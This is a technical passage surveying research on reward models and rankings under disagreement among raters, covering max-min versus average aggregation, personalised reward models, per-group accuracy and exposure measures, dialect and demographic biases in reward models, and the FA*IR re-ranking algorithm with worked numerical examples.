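They also tested unanimous labels on prompts and responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Three simulated groups preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. For DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, the researchers resampled the simulated votes for each pair until all three groups agreed, so they didn't have to discard any pairs. With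 real raters, a developer would also have to pay for the votes where the groups disagreed.

#### Repeated questions

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, studied rankings of language models by average utility when each person compares the same two models several times on the same task. The most direct method averages maximum likelihood estimates that are limited to the range of possible gaps. If the smallest difference in average utility between two models halves, this method can need four times as many repeats per person, while better methods need only a fixed number of extra repeats. They proved that no method can improve on the better methods' rate.

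One of the better methods changes how to estimate the gap between two models' scores from one person's repeated choices. If the person picks one model in W of d comparisons, the usual estimate is proportional to log(W/(d − W)), which is infinite when W = d. Aiyer and Shao replace the logarithm with H_W − H_{d−W}, where H_k is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. Someone who picks the same model all five times then contributes 2.28 instead of infinity, and the remaining bias shrinks exponentially as d grows.

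The theory assumes that repeated choices are independent, but people may remember their earlier answers. Existing data also contain few repeats. In Chatbot Arena's January 2024 data, 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average, and usually on different prompts.

### Detecting disagreement from anonymous labels

Developers with only anonymous labels can still look for signs of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which a reward model gives each response a range of possible rewards. In one version, every response has a mean μ and a spread s, and

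$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1, response a wins 92% of the time when both spreads are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2. Another version assigns probabilities to a set of evenly spaced rewards.

They summarize the effect of hidden context with r², the share of the variation in reward that the text explains. A lower r² means that more of the variation comes from something that isn't in the model's input. The unknown scale discussed in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* doesn't affect r², because r² is a ratio.

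In Anthropic's data, raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The version of the method with means and spreads had an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for both together. The method therefore detected the mixture without data on which instructions applied to each pair.

They then used the spreads to choose safer responses. On a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its range reduced this to 13.4% in the version with evenly spaced rewards. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

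The same rule could harm minorities. A spiritual reply to the grieving user gets a wide spread of scores because some people value it highly and others dislike it. Scoring it by the bottom of its range would ignore the people who want it.

### Average reward or the worst-off group

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy for everyone should maximize the average reward. A common alternative, often called max-min, maximizes the reward of the group that gets the least. In the summary example, the lowest reward any group gets is 1 for a medium summary and 0 for the others, so max-min selects medium. Pooled fitting also selected medium, but by accident rather than because it gives every group some reward.

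However, comparisons never determine the constant added to all of a group's rewards. For example, subtracting 5 from all of group A's rewards changes none of its predicted choices. The table shows what happens after this subtraction.

| Summary | Average before | Lowest before | Average after | Lowest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.33 | 0 | −0.33 | −5 |
| Medium | 1.00 | 1 | −0.67 | −4 |
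| Long | 1.33 | 0 | −0.33 | −1 |

The averages all fall by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. Max-min switches from medium to long because group A now looks worst off whatever the policy writes. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a rule that combines the groups' rewards for each response can avoid this problem only if it is a weighted sum of those rewards, possibly plus a constant. The weights needn't be equal, but Shirali and colleagues think unequal ones need a strong justification.

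#### Two methods from 2024

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a max-min method that requires data on which labels came from the same rater, but not on which group the rater belongs to. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. It then retrains each model on the labels from its assigned raters and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. During policy training, each step updates the policy in favour of the group with the lowest reward.

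Their experiments also show that a single reward model can predict a minority's preferences poorly. With two simulated groups of equal size, it predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy rose to 71.6% for the majority and fell to 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. The max-min policy's answers beat the original model's in 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. A policy trained on pooled labels with the 10:1 ratio won 55.1% and 45.1% of comparisons, respectively. The test used only 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

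In a smaller test, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The pooled policy wrote positive reviews that were too long, while the max-min policy wrote short, positive ones. These groups didn't really conflict, since one review could satisfy both.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adapted DPO to minimize the highest training loss of any group. The algorithm increases a group's weight whenever its loss is high. The loss depends only on reward differences, so adding an unknown constant to a group's rewards doesn't change it. Each prompt includes the group's name, so the policy can learn a different answer for each group.

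Ramesh and colleagues tested their method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a language model with 2 billion parameters. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-served country, and it narrowed the differences between countries. They acknowledge that protecting the worst-served group can lower average performance, and that the method offers little benefit when groups are equally large and equally easy to learn. A group can also have a high loss without being neglected. If its labels are random, its average loss can't fall below 0.69, and the algorithm may keep giving it more weight although there is nothing to learn.

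#### What defenders of max-min can answer

A developer can compare each group's gain over a shared baseline, such as the average reward the group gets from the starting model, rather than raw rewards. The unknown constant then cancels. Suppose the starting model writes short, medium and long summaries equally often. Always writing medium summaries then gives groups A and B a gain of −0.67 and group C a gain of 0.67. Always writing short ones, or always writing long ones, leaves one group with −1.67. Keeping the starting mix gives every group a gain of zero, the best possible result for the worst-off group in this example.

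The proof about weighted sums doesn't rule this out, because it covers only rules that evaluate one response at a time, and the baseline depends on all the responses. But the baseline needs its own justification, because if the starting model already serves one group well, further gains for that group will look as important as gains for a group it serves badly.

Defenders can also point out that the average relies on a questionable comparison of how much different raters care, because the Bradley-Terry model measures this by how consistently they choose. A rater who picks the preferred reply 95% of the time gets a gap of 2.9, while one who cares just as much but is tired, and picks it 70% of the time, gets a gap of 0.85. The average then gives the first rater more than three times as much influence.

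The two aims are closely related. *MPO* (2025) describes max-min as a weighted sum of group rewards, with weights chosen to make the sum as low as possible. A developer who wants to favour disadvantaged groups could instead fix the weights in advance, which would keep the target well defined. Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might do this, and describe the choice of rule as a social and policy question.

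### Separate rewards for different users

A system that knows who is asking can give different people different answers. Personalised reward models use information about the user, but they can still serve people with unusual preferences badly because most of the training data comes from people with more common ones. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) try to improve accuracy for minorities without lowering it for the majority.

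PAFO first trains a personalised reward model on all users' data, then makes a copy for each minority group and trains it further on that group's data. These copies become teachers for one final model. For each training pair, the teacher for the user's group estimates the probability that the user prefers one response, and the final model learns to match both this probability and the actual label. After training, the final model needs only the user's ID and some of their earlier choices, not a group label.

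The table gives pair accuracy on two datasets. Reweighting means training the personalised model with extra weight on minority labels.

| Model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personalised | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Minority specialist | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
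| Reweighting | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Most of the minority's improvement over the ordinary model comes from personalisation, and PAFO adds about 5 points. The specialists serve minorities much better but do badly for the majority, so a system that could reliably recognise a user's group might do better by keeping the specialists separate.

All the users were simulated. In Personal-LLM, each of 100 users had preferences defined by a different weighted combination of ten existing reward models. The minority was the 15 users whose choices the others shared least. Each had 20 test pairs, so PAFO's lead over reweighting in this group amounts to five pairs out of 300. In DSP, each of 500 users preferred one of five styles, such as business or literature. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check the results with people and that the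 method assumes stable preferences. The method also can't help with a new user whose preferences are unknown, so the developer still has to choose a default for them.

### Telling bias from a different preference

BARP, which estimates each rater's offset and subtracts it, would treat spiritual replies as an item group. Suppose 30% of raters favour spiritual replies by 2 points and 70% favour secular replies by 2. If the developer treats the majority as unbiased and subtracts the minority's offset, spiritual replies score 2 points lower for everyone. The minority's preference disappears from the reward, even though those raters correctly labelled what they wanted. The equal-groups assumption would give both kinds of reply the same average score, which also ignores how many people want each.

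Setting the average offset to zero gives a better result. Spiritual replies then score 0.8 points lower than secular ones, which is the average difference in reward across all raters. BARP uses the same calculation to remove bias, but here the offsets are preferences and the score is their average. A believer using the chatbot would still usually get a secular reply unless the system had information about that user.

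Before subtracting anything, a developer can give raters reliable information and ask whether they would still make the same choices. If a rater who preferred a reply saying muscle turns into fat changes their mind, that suggests the original choice was an error. Information about grief, however, is unlikely to change a believer's preference for a spiritual reply.

*Whose?* warns that raters' behaviour reflects circumstances such as fatigue, time pressure and language fluency, as well as their preferences. A developer could ask the same raters to judge some pairs again when they are rested and have more time. If a difference between groups shrinks under these conditions, it probably was not a difference in taste. Distributional preference learning could help choose which pairs to check, since a wide spread in its predicted scores can come from either mistakes or disagreement.

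It also helps to know whether raters are judging replies for themselves or for someone else. *Whose?* draws on the work of the economist Amartya Sen, who distinguished preferences about one's own life from "nosy" preferences about other people's. PRISM participants rated replies to their own prompts, so their ratings are good evidence of what they want to receive. A contractor who votes against a spiritual reply to a stranger may be expressing a view about what the stranger should receive.

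Prejudice can pass all of these checks except the last. A rater may consistently penalize replies in African American English, even when rested and fully informed. If the user wrote in that dialect and wants an answer in it, the developer has a reason to treat the penalty as an offset and remove it, because the user's preference should count for more than the rater's.

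## Measuring accuracy for each group

A correction can make a ranking more accurate overall but less accurate for one group. To check for this, Ahnert and colleagues calculate a separate error for each item group, the Group-Conditioned Weighted Kemeny Distance. It requires the items' true scores, which preference data rarely include. The nearest equivalent for a reward model is its pair accuracy on each rater group's labels, which measures agreement with the group rather than correctness.

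### Error and exposure in a ranking

For an item group G, the error is

$$D_G = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{misordered pairs}} (t_i - t_j)^2}{\sum_{\text{all pairs}} (t_i - t_j)^2}}$$

where t is the true score and both sums cover only pairs with at least one member in G. The error is 0 if the ranking gets all these pairs right and 1 if it gets them all wrong. Because of the squares, swapping two candidates who are 3 points apart counts nine times as much as swapping two who are 1 point apart.

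Suppose groups A and B have two candidates each, with true scores A1 = 3, B1 = 2, A2 = 1 and B2 = 0. Raters underrate group B by 1.5 points, so the recovered order is A1, A2, B1, B2. The only misordered pair is B1 and A2, whose true scores have a squared gap of 1. The five pairs that involve group A have squared gaps of 4, 1, 9, 1 and 1, which add up to 16. The squared gaps for the five pairs that involve group B also add up to 16. Both groups therefore have an error of √(1/16), or 0.25, although the mistake helped A2 and hurt B1.

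Ahnert and colleagues define the error difference as the unprivileged group's error minus the privileged group's. Here it is zero, so it misses the bias. They also measure exposure, which depends only on the positions a group's members occupy:

$$\text{Exp}_G = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{i \in G} \frac{1}{\log_2(\text{position}_i + 2)}$$

With positions counted from 0, first place is worth 1, second place 0.63, third 0.50 and fourth 0.43. The table compares the true order with two wrong ones. The ranking in the last row swaps the two members of group B.

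| Recovered order | Error, A | Error, B | Exposure, A | Exposure, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, B1, A2, B2 (true order) | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| A1, A2, B1, B2 (B underrated) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| A1, B2, A2, B1 (B's members swapped) | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

Exposure detects the offset but not the swap, and the error difference detects the swap but not the offset. Group A has more exposure even in the true order because its candidates are better on average, so equal exposure is a sensible target only under the equal-groups assumption.

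A misordered mixed pair adds the same amount to the top of both groups' formulas. If the groups are also the same size and have the same distribution of true scores, the bottom of the formula is the same for both. Call it T, and let W_A and W_B be the sums of squared gaps over misordered pairs within each group. Then

$$D_B^2 - D_A^2 = \frac{W_B - W_A}{T}$$

so the two errors can differ only because of mistakes within groups. A uniform offset doesn't change the order within a group, and its effect on mixed pairs cancels out of the difference.

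The simulation results are consistent with this. Despite the bias, the difference in error between the groups stayed small when the simulated platform chose candidates at random, but grew when it kept choosing candidates who already ranked highly. Most of these candidates came from the favoured group, so the other group took part in fewer comparisons and the methods recovered the order within that group less accurately.

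On the age-matched photographs, ranking methods that ignore gender had somewhat higher errors for women. The men and women in this set have identical age distributions, so the formula above applies exactly. The difference must come from mistakes in ordering women among themselves, even though raters also underestimated women's ages.

If the groups differ in size, an offset does produce an error difference, but its sign can be misleading. With 70 candidates in one group and 30 in the other, mixed pairs make up 47% of the larger group's pairs and 83% of the smaller group's. If all the mistakes are in mixed pairs and both groups have the same spread of true scores, the smaller group's error is about a third higher, whichever group the raters favour.

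*Fair Active Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (Gorantla and Ahmadian, 2024) avoids this problem by counting each mistake only against the candidate it ranks too low. A candidate's error is the largest amount by which their true score exceeds that of someone ranked above them. In the example, B1 has an error of 1 and everyone else has 0, so all the error is in group B.

Gorantla and Ahmadian also show that a ranking can represent groups proportionally and still rank one group less accurately. In one of their examples, six candidates belong to a majority and three to a minority, and every three consecutive places contain two majority candidates and one minority candidate. But the ranking places every minority candidate one position too low, so the minority bears all the error. Re-ranking to guarantee a group's share of places can improve its exposure without fixing errors of this kind.

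### Pair accuracy for a rater group

A developer can group a reward model's held-out pairs by the raters' group and calculate pair accuracy for each group, which is the share of the group's pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher. This doesn't require true scores.

Suppose 80% of raters belong to a majority and 20% to a minority, and the two groups disagree on 30% of prompts. Every rater contributes the same number of labels, and raters within a group always agree. A reward model that always follows the majority scores 100% on the majority's labels, 70% on the minority's and 94% overall. Its overall accuracy is high even though it ranks the minority's preferred response lower on every prompt where the groups disagree.

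A single set of scores can't match both groups' preferences on those prompts. If the model agreed with the minority on half of them, its accuracy would be 85% with each group and overall. Training for equal accuracy would therefore lower overall accuracy by 9 points here, even with unlimited data. Measuring accuracy separately on the disputed prompts shows the conflict more clearly, because the model that follows the majority scores 100% there with one group and 0% with the other.

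High accuracy shows only that the model agrees with the raters. If a group prefers replies in standard English out of prejudice, a reward model that has learned the prejudice will score well on that group's labels, and removing it would lower the model's accuracy. In a ranking with known true scores, removing a bias should reduce the error, so a successful correction can worsen one measure and improve the other.

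Comparing two groups also requires them to have judged similar prompts, so the shared prompts in Community Alignment suit this better than PRISM's, which differ from person to person. Community Alignment also has more conversations from each person, with a median of 26 compared with 6 in PRISM, which helps when a group has few members.

### Noise and disagreement set different ceilings

Even a perfect reward model wouldn't match every label, because raters sometimes choose differently when they see the same pair again (label noise). In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgments after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons.

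Suppose a rater picks their usual favourite with probability q, independently each time. The chance of making the same choice twice is q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.68 when q is 0.8. A model that always predicted each rater's usual favourite would then match only 80% of their labels. If some pairs are harder than others, the same repeat rate implies that the highest possible accuracy is somewhere between 68% and 80%. This estimate is rough because it is based on ten people and 75 comparisons.

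Noise also makes differences between groups look smaller. If everyone in the majority–minority example picks their favourite 80% of the time, the model's accuracy is 80% for the majority and 62% for the minority. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 18, although the model predicts the minority's favourites as poorly as before.

Disagreement within a group also limits accuracy. Suppose the members of a group always repeat their own choices, but split 70 to 30 on every prompt. A reward model that doesn't take the member's identity as input can match at most 70% of the labels, however many it is trained on. A personalised reward model could match 100%, because each member is consistent. If the raters were noisy instead, identifying them wouldn't remove the limit.

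*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) provides some evidence of how much individuals differ. Three people labelled each item, and the majority label matched an individual's own label 79.8% of the time for harmlessness and 76.7% for helpfulness. Each person's vote counted towards the majority, so these figures couldn't have fallen below 67%. Leaving out items where all three gave different answers, this means all three agreed on roughly 40% of the harmlessness items and 30% of the helpfulness items. Because there was only one round of labelling, we can't tell how much of the disagreement was noise.

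*TripScore* (2025), a study of travel planning, uses a formula that assumes all disagreement is noise around one correct answer. With three possible answers, 71.7% agreement between people implies that a typical person is right 83.9% of the time. The formula then converts the model's 60.3% agreement with people to 68.9% agreement with the correct answer. But people could agree just as often if they knew exactly what they wanted and wanted different trips, in which case there would be no single correct answer.

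The maximum accuracy a reward model can reach can also differ between groups. If secular raters mostly agree with one another and religious raters belong to several faiths with different views, a reward model will probably be less accurate on the religious raters' labels, even if it was trained only on them. A developer can estimate each group's maximum by having several members judge the same pairs and checking how often one member's choice matches the majority of the others. Having the same people judge some pairs again would separate inconsistency in each person's choices from disagreement between people.

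The number of labels per item also affects measured accuracy. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared language models' judgments with the ratings of different demographic groups. Some groups had five ratings for an item, while many items had only one from a Black or Asian rater. Five ratings usually spread over several points on the scale, so they are easier to match than one. When the researchers kept one rating per group, the gaps between groups shrank substantially for models without instruction training, and a few reversed. For instruction-trained models, the gaps by race also shrank but didn't disappear. These models were judges rather than reward models, but unequal numbers of raters could distort a reward model's results in the same way.

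### Results for groups of raters

The clearest 2026 measurements of pair accuracy by rater group come from Zhao and colleagues, who used simulated users. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model was much less accurate for the minority on both of their datasets, and on DSP it matched only 31.5% of the minority's choices.

The DSP minority result is worse than guessing because of how the researchers built the test. Academic style was the favourite of 60% of users, business style of 25%, and three other styles of 5% each. Each test pair compared a user's favourite style with one of the other four, chosen at random, so a minority user's favourite faced one of the two popular styles half the time. A model that always preferred the popular styles and guessed in the other pairs would score 25% for these users. The low accuracy suggests that the model learned the majority's preferences well and applied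 them to everyone.

Zhao and colleagues also calculated each user's support rate, or how often other users share that user's preferences. On Personal-LLM, users with a support rate 10 percentage points higher had accuracy about 8 points higher. Two of the personalised methods they tested did worse than the ordinary model for the Personal-LLM minority, scoring 50.3% and 34.0% compared with 56.7%.

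Results for real rater groups are harder to obtain. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public preference datasets rarely include demographic information as detailed as PRISM's. Raj trained a reward model on 1,113 PRISM participants and tested it on 5,402 pairs from 278 others. Its accuracy for all the new raters together was 64.0%, about 3 points higher than that of a much smaller model. Since only one person judged each PRISM prompt, the dataset can't show how much of the 36% error comes from noise, disagreement or a poor model.

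*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports accuracy for ten cultures, each with its own language. The groups are the cultures and languages of the test items. One leading reward model's accuracy ranged from 67.6% in Arabic to 78.1% in German. The researchers built the response pairs, and three annotators checked whether the preferred responses were culturally appropriate and the rejected ones factually accurate. The lower score in Arabic may reflect a weaker grasp of the language as well as weaker knowledge of Arab culture, and the results don't show whose preferences the model follows.

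### Dialect as an item group

Dialect studies group texts, so their groups are closer to the item groups in ranking research. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, their term for African American English. They started with RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model must score the better of two responses higher. Removing the programming examples left 1,843 pairs. They then used rules for grammar and pronunciation to translate the prompts and both responses into African American Language.

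All 17 models were less accurate on the translated text, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher than a reply revealing the PIN when the text was in standard English, but did the reverse when the text was in African American Language.

This test measures whether a model scores good responses above bad ones within the dialect, much as the error difference depends on mistakes within groups. It can't detect a uniform dialect penalty, because both responses are in the same dialect and the penalty cancels. To look for a penalty, Mire and colleagues compared each response's score in the dialect with its score in standard English. All 17 models scored the standard English versions higher on average, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations.

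The penalty is less certain for natural writing. African American Language speakers had rated the pronunciation rules highly for preserving meaning but only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have scored the texts lower because they were awkward. Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 texts, mostly from Twitter, that people had translated into standard English. Six models scored the standard English versions significantly higher, nine scored the African American Language versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. This comparison also has a weakness, because the texts weren't replies to anything and the researchers scored them with an empty prompt.

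A developer could test for a penalty more directly by running best-of-n selection on equally good replies in both dialects and counting how often a reply in each dialect is selected. This would measure exposure, counting only first place. The test would detect a uniform offset between the dialects, which pair accuracy within each dialect would miss.

### Average rewards for different prompts

In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) wanted to compare groups that ask different questions. Their groups were academic authors in eight fields, including physics, economics and computer science. For each field, they collected 2,000 paper abstracts from the preprint server arXiv and used eight reward models to score each abstract as a reply to a request to write one for the paper's title. Song and colleagues argued that a fair reward model should give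 every field the same average score, because experts wrote all the abstracts. None of the models did, and for each model the average scores differed significantly between at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields.

These differences can't show that a policy will serve one field worse, because they may come only from the arbitrary constant that a reward model can add to the score of every response to a prompt.

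*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found both this harmless constant and a preference that does affect training. The groups in this study are the people described in prompts. The researchers scored identical responses to prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender. On average, the reward was about 0.24 higher when the prompt described the person as white or male. This difference doesn't affect GRPO, a training method that compares several responses to the same prompt. But the reward model also gave higher scores to responses tailored to the demographic details in the prompt, and GRPO does train a policy to produce those.

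Song and colleagues also concluded that better reward models tend to be fairer. They divided the largest gap in average reward between two fields by the model's overall average reward, and found that the two highest-ranked models on RewardBench had the smallest percentages, 12.5% and 9.8%. But this percentage depends on where a model's reward scale happens to start. If two fields have average rewards of 1 and 2, the result is 67%, but if they have 11 and 12, it is 9%, although the gap is the same. One model in the study had a result of −112% because its average reward was negative.

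Their F-statistics don't have this problem, because they compare the variation between fields with the variation within them. The second-ranked model had the lowest F-statistic, at 70, but the top-ranked one had the second highest, at 428. Among the other seven, higher-ranked models tended to have lower values, so the results offer some support for the conclusion, although the top-ranked model is a large exception. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined five high-ranking reward models in detail, compared benchmark scores with social bias in a wider pool, and reached the conclusion in its title.

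### Whose opinions reward models match

In *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), Elle compared seven reward models with the opinions of survey respondents and PRISM participants. The groups are made up of these people, not the raters who trained the models. One part of the study used 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and 60 demographic groups. For each question, Elle scored every answer and converted the scores into percentages with the same exponential formula as the Bradley-Terry model. She then measured how closely these percentages matched each group's answers, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

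On PRISM, the reward models' match with all participants together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. On the Pew questions, the models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They matched best with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Adding a description of a group to the prompt didn't reliably bring a model's scores closer to that group's opinions.

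How closely a reward model matches a group depends on the scale of its rewards. If two answers have rewards of 1 and 0, the formula gives 73% and 27%. Doubling the rewards changes this to 88% and 12%, although the order stays the same. A reward model that gives all answers similar scores will produce nearly equal percentages, so it will look closest to whichever group is most divided. This might partly explain why different models tend to match the same groups best. Comparing each model's highest-scoring answer with each group's most popular answer would avoid the problem, but it would ignore minorities within the group.

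### People shown in generated images

Reward models for image generators score how well a picture fits a prompt or how attractive people would find it. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, studied several of these models. They grouped pictures by the people shown in them, so these are item groups. They first compared the scores of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. Two models trained on human preferences, HPS and ImageReward, generally ranked pictures of white people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest. This held even when the prompt was an unflattering description such as "dishonest".

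All the pictures in a comparison had the same prompt, so these differences don't cancel as they could in the study of abstracts. To see their effect, the researchers started with pictures of people from different groups and paired them with prompts that didn't mention race or gender, such as "a photo of a doctor". They then repeatedly adjusted the random noise that the generator turns into a picture, each time to raise the reward.

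Of the people who didn't appear white at the start, 89.2% appeared white at the end with HPS and 76.1% with ImageReward, compared with 36.2% with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. People who appeared white at the start mostly stayed that way. When the researchers lowered the reward instead, people who didn't appear white generally stayed that way too, which suggests that the reward caused the change, not the process of adjusting the noise. The researchers used an image classifier to judge race, so some of the recorded changes may be classification errors.

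Optimising a generator for PickScore, another model trained on human preferences, also increased the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work, by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Average accuracy on held-out human preferences might not reveal either problem, especially if the raters shared the bias. The researchers found both by checking which pictures the reward model scored higher and how a generator's pictures changed when it was optimised for those scores.

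## Re-ranking for group representation with FA*IR

FA*IR reorders a finished ranking so that every top section contains a minimum number of candidates from a protected group, without changing the group's scores. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017) designed it for lists of people, such as search results on a recruitment site. They searched for economists on XING, a careers site used mainly in German-speaking countries, and got 40 profiles. Women made up 27% of the 40 but held only one of the first ten places.

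### From a target share to a new order

The user chooses the protected group and a target share, p. The algorithm can't determine whether a group's low position is deserved, so Zehlike and colleagues expect the user to know that it isn't, and to take p from a law or a voluntary commitment. In Spain, for example, women must make up at least 40% of political candidates in larger voting districts.

A fair list can fall a little short of p by chance. FA*IR allows for this by comparing the list with a series of coin tosses, in which each place goes to the protected group with probability p. If the first k places include x protected candidates, the chance that the tosses would produce x or fewer is

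$$F(x; k, p) = \sum_{j=0}^{x} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

The first k places pass if this chance is greater than the significance level, α. With p = 0.5, α = 0.1 and women as the protected group, the first three places can pass without including a woman, because the chance is 0.5³, or 0.125. For four places the chance falls to 0.0625, so the first woman must appear by position 4. The same calculation requires a second woman by position 7 and a third by position 9. A target of 50% therefore guarantees women only three of the first ten places.

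The algorithm then merges two lists, one of women and one of men, each in order of score. If the ranking needs another woman at the next place to meet its minimum, the algorithm adds the highest-scoring remaining woman. Otherwise it adds the highest-scoring remaining candidate of either sex. The table shows the result for seven men (M1 to M7) and three women (W1 to W3).

| Position | Original list (score) | Minimum number of women so far | After FA*IR |
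|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M1 (10) | 0 | M1 |
| 2 | M2 (9) | 0 | M2 |
| 3 | M3 (8) | 0 | M3 |
| 4 | M4 (7) | 1 | W1 |
| 5 | M5 (6) | 1 | M4 |
| 6 | W1 (5) | 1 | M5 |
| 7 | M6 (4) | 2 | W2 |
| 8 | M7 (3) | 2 | M6 |
| 9 | W2 (2) | 3 | W3 |
| 10 | W3 (1) | 3 | M7 |

The women keep their order among themselves, and so do the men. Some men now rank below women whose scores are up to 2 points lower. Zehlike and colleagues proved that this maximum gap is the smallest possible for any ranking that meets the minimum counts and preserves the order within each group.

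Checking ten positions gives a list several chances to fail. If a fair coin toss decides whether each place goes to a man or a woman, 12.9% of ten-person lists fall below the minimum count at some position, although the significance level is 10%. Longer lists fail more often. FA*IR corrects for this by using a stricter significance level at each position, which is 0.0207 for a list of 100 when p is 0.5. The first woman must then appear by position 6 instead of position 4.

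The original correction didn't work for very short lists with a low p. *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA*IR with Two Protected Groups* (Zehlike, Sühr and Castillo, 2020) replaced it with an exact calculation. Each list length allows only a limited number of tables of minimum counts, so the overall failure rate can't always be exactly 10%. For ten places and p = 0.5, the closest rate is 11.1%. The corrected table is the same as the one above except that the third woman must appear by position 10.

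### When a minimum share improves accuracy

The first experiments with FA*IR couldn't show that it made a ranking more accurate, because they treated the original scores as the measure of quality. One of them used COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether people will reoffend, to select the 1,000 lowest-risk people from about 18,000. African Americans made up 51% of the full group but only 25% of those selected. With p = 0.5, FA*IR raised their share to 46%, and the largest drop for any one person was 319 places. That drop made the ranking less accurate if the COMPAS scores were right, but if they were biased against African Americans, some of the re-ranking corrected an error.

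Suppose raters underrated the women in the ten-person list by 2.5 points, so their true scores are 7.5, 4.5 and 3.5. The original list then has 5 of its 45 pairs in the wrong order, and FA*IR restores the true order. If the raters were unbiased, the original list was correct and FA*IR puts 5 pairs in the wrong order. FA*IR produces the same list in both cases because its inputs are the same.

The usual reason to expect re-ranking to improve accuracy is the equal-groups assumption, that true scores have the same distribution in both groups. If it holds, each group's share of any top section should be close to its share of the whole pool, and a large shortfall suggests bias. If the distributions differ, the shortfall may be correct, and filling it would then make the ranking less accurate.

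The groups' true averages don't have to be equal. In the example with a bias of 2.5 points, the men's is 6.7 and the women's is 5.2, but the true order still meets the minimum counts. The size of the bias matters more. If raters underrated the women by only 1.5 points, FA*IR would correct two pairs and put three others in the wrong order. FA*IR doesn't estimate the bias, so it can't make a smaller change when the bias is small.

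### The methods in the 2026 experiments

Ahnert and colleagues tested FA*IR on 400 simulated candidates whose true scores they knew. The candidates were in two equal-sized groups, and raters underrated one group. Both groups' true scores came from the same distribution, so the equal-groups assumption held. They drew a separate bias for each underrated candidate, so the bias also disturbed the order within that group, which FA*IR can't repair.

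In each of 500 rounds, they selected 80 candidates, paired them at random and simulated a vote on each pair. That makes 20,000 comparisons, or an average of 100 per candidate. They selected candidates in three ways:

- Random selection gave everyone the same chance.
- Oversampling took three-quarters of the candidates from the underrated group, as an organiser might do to give its members more chances to compete.
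- Rank-based selection favoured candidates near the top of the current ranking, much as popular search results attract more attention.

They then recovered rankings with four methods. Rank Centrality, the random walk from losers to winners, was one of them.

David's Score, which dates from 1987, is simpler. Let a_ij be the share of comparisons that candidate i won against j. Adding up these shares over all i's opponents gives W_i, and adding up the shares that i lost gives L_i. The score is

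$$\text{DS}_i = W_i + \sum_j a_{ij} W_j - L_i - \sum_j a_{ji} L_j$$

The two sums give extra credit for beating opponents who win often, and an extra penalty for losing to opponents who lose often. The three essays in the earlier example get scores of 1.4, 0 and −1.4. The method is quick, but it uses only a candidate's opponents and their records, so a candidate who beats a set of weak opponents can rank too high.

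*GNNRank* (He, Gan and colleagues, 2022) is much more complex. It builds on SerialRank, an older method that assumes two candidates who beat and lose to the same opponents should rank close together. SerialRank measures how closely each pair's records agree, then uses an eigenvector to place similar candidates near each other along a line. GNNRank uses a neural network to learn the similarity measure from the comparison graph, training only on the comparisons, without any true ranks.

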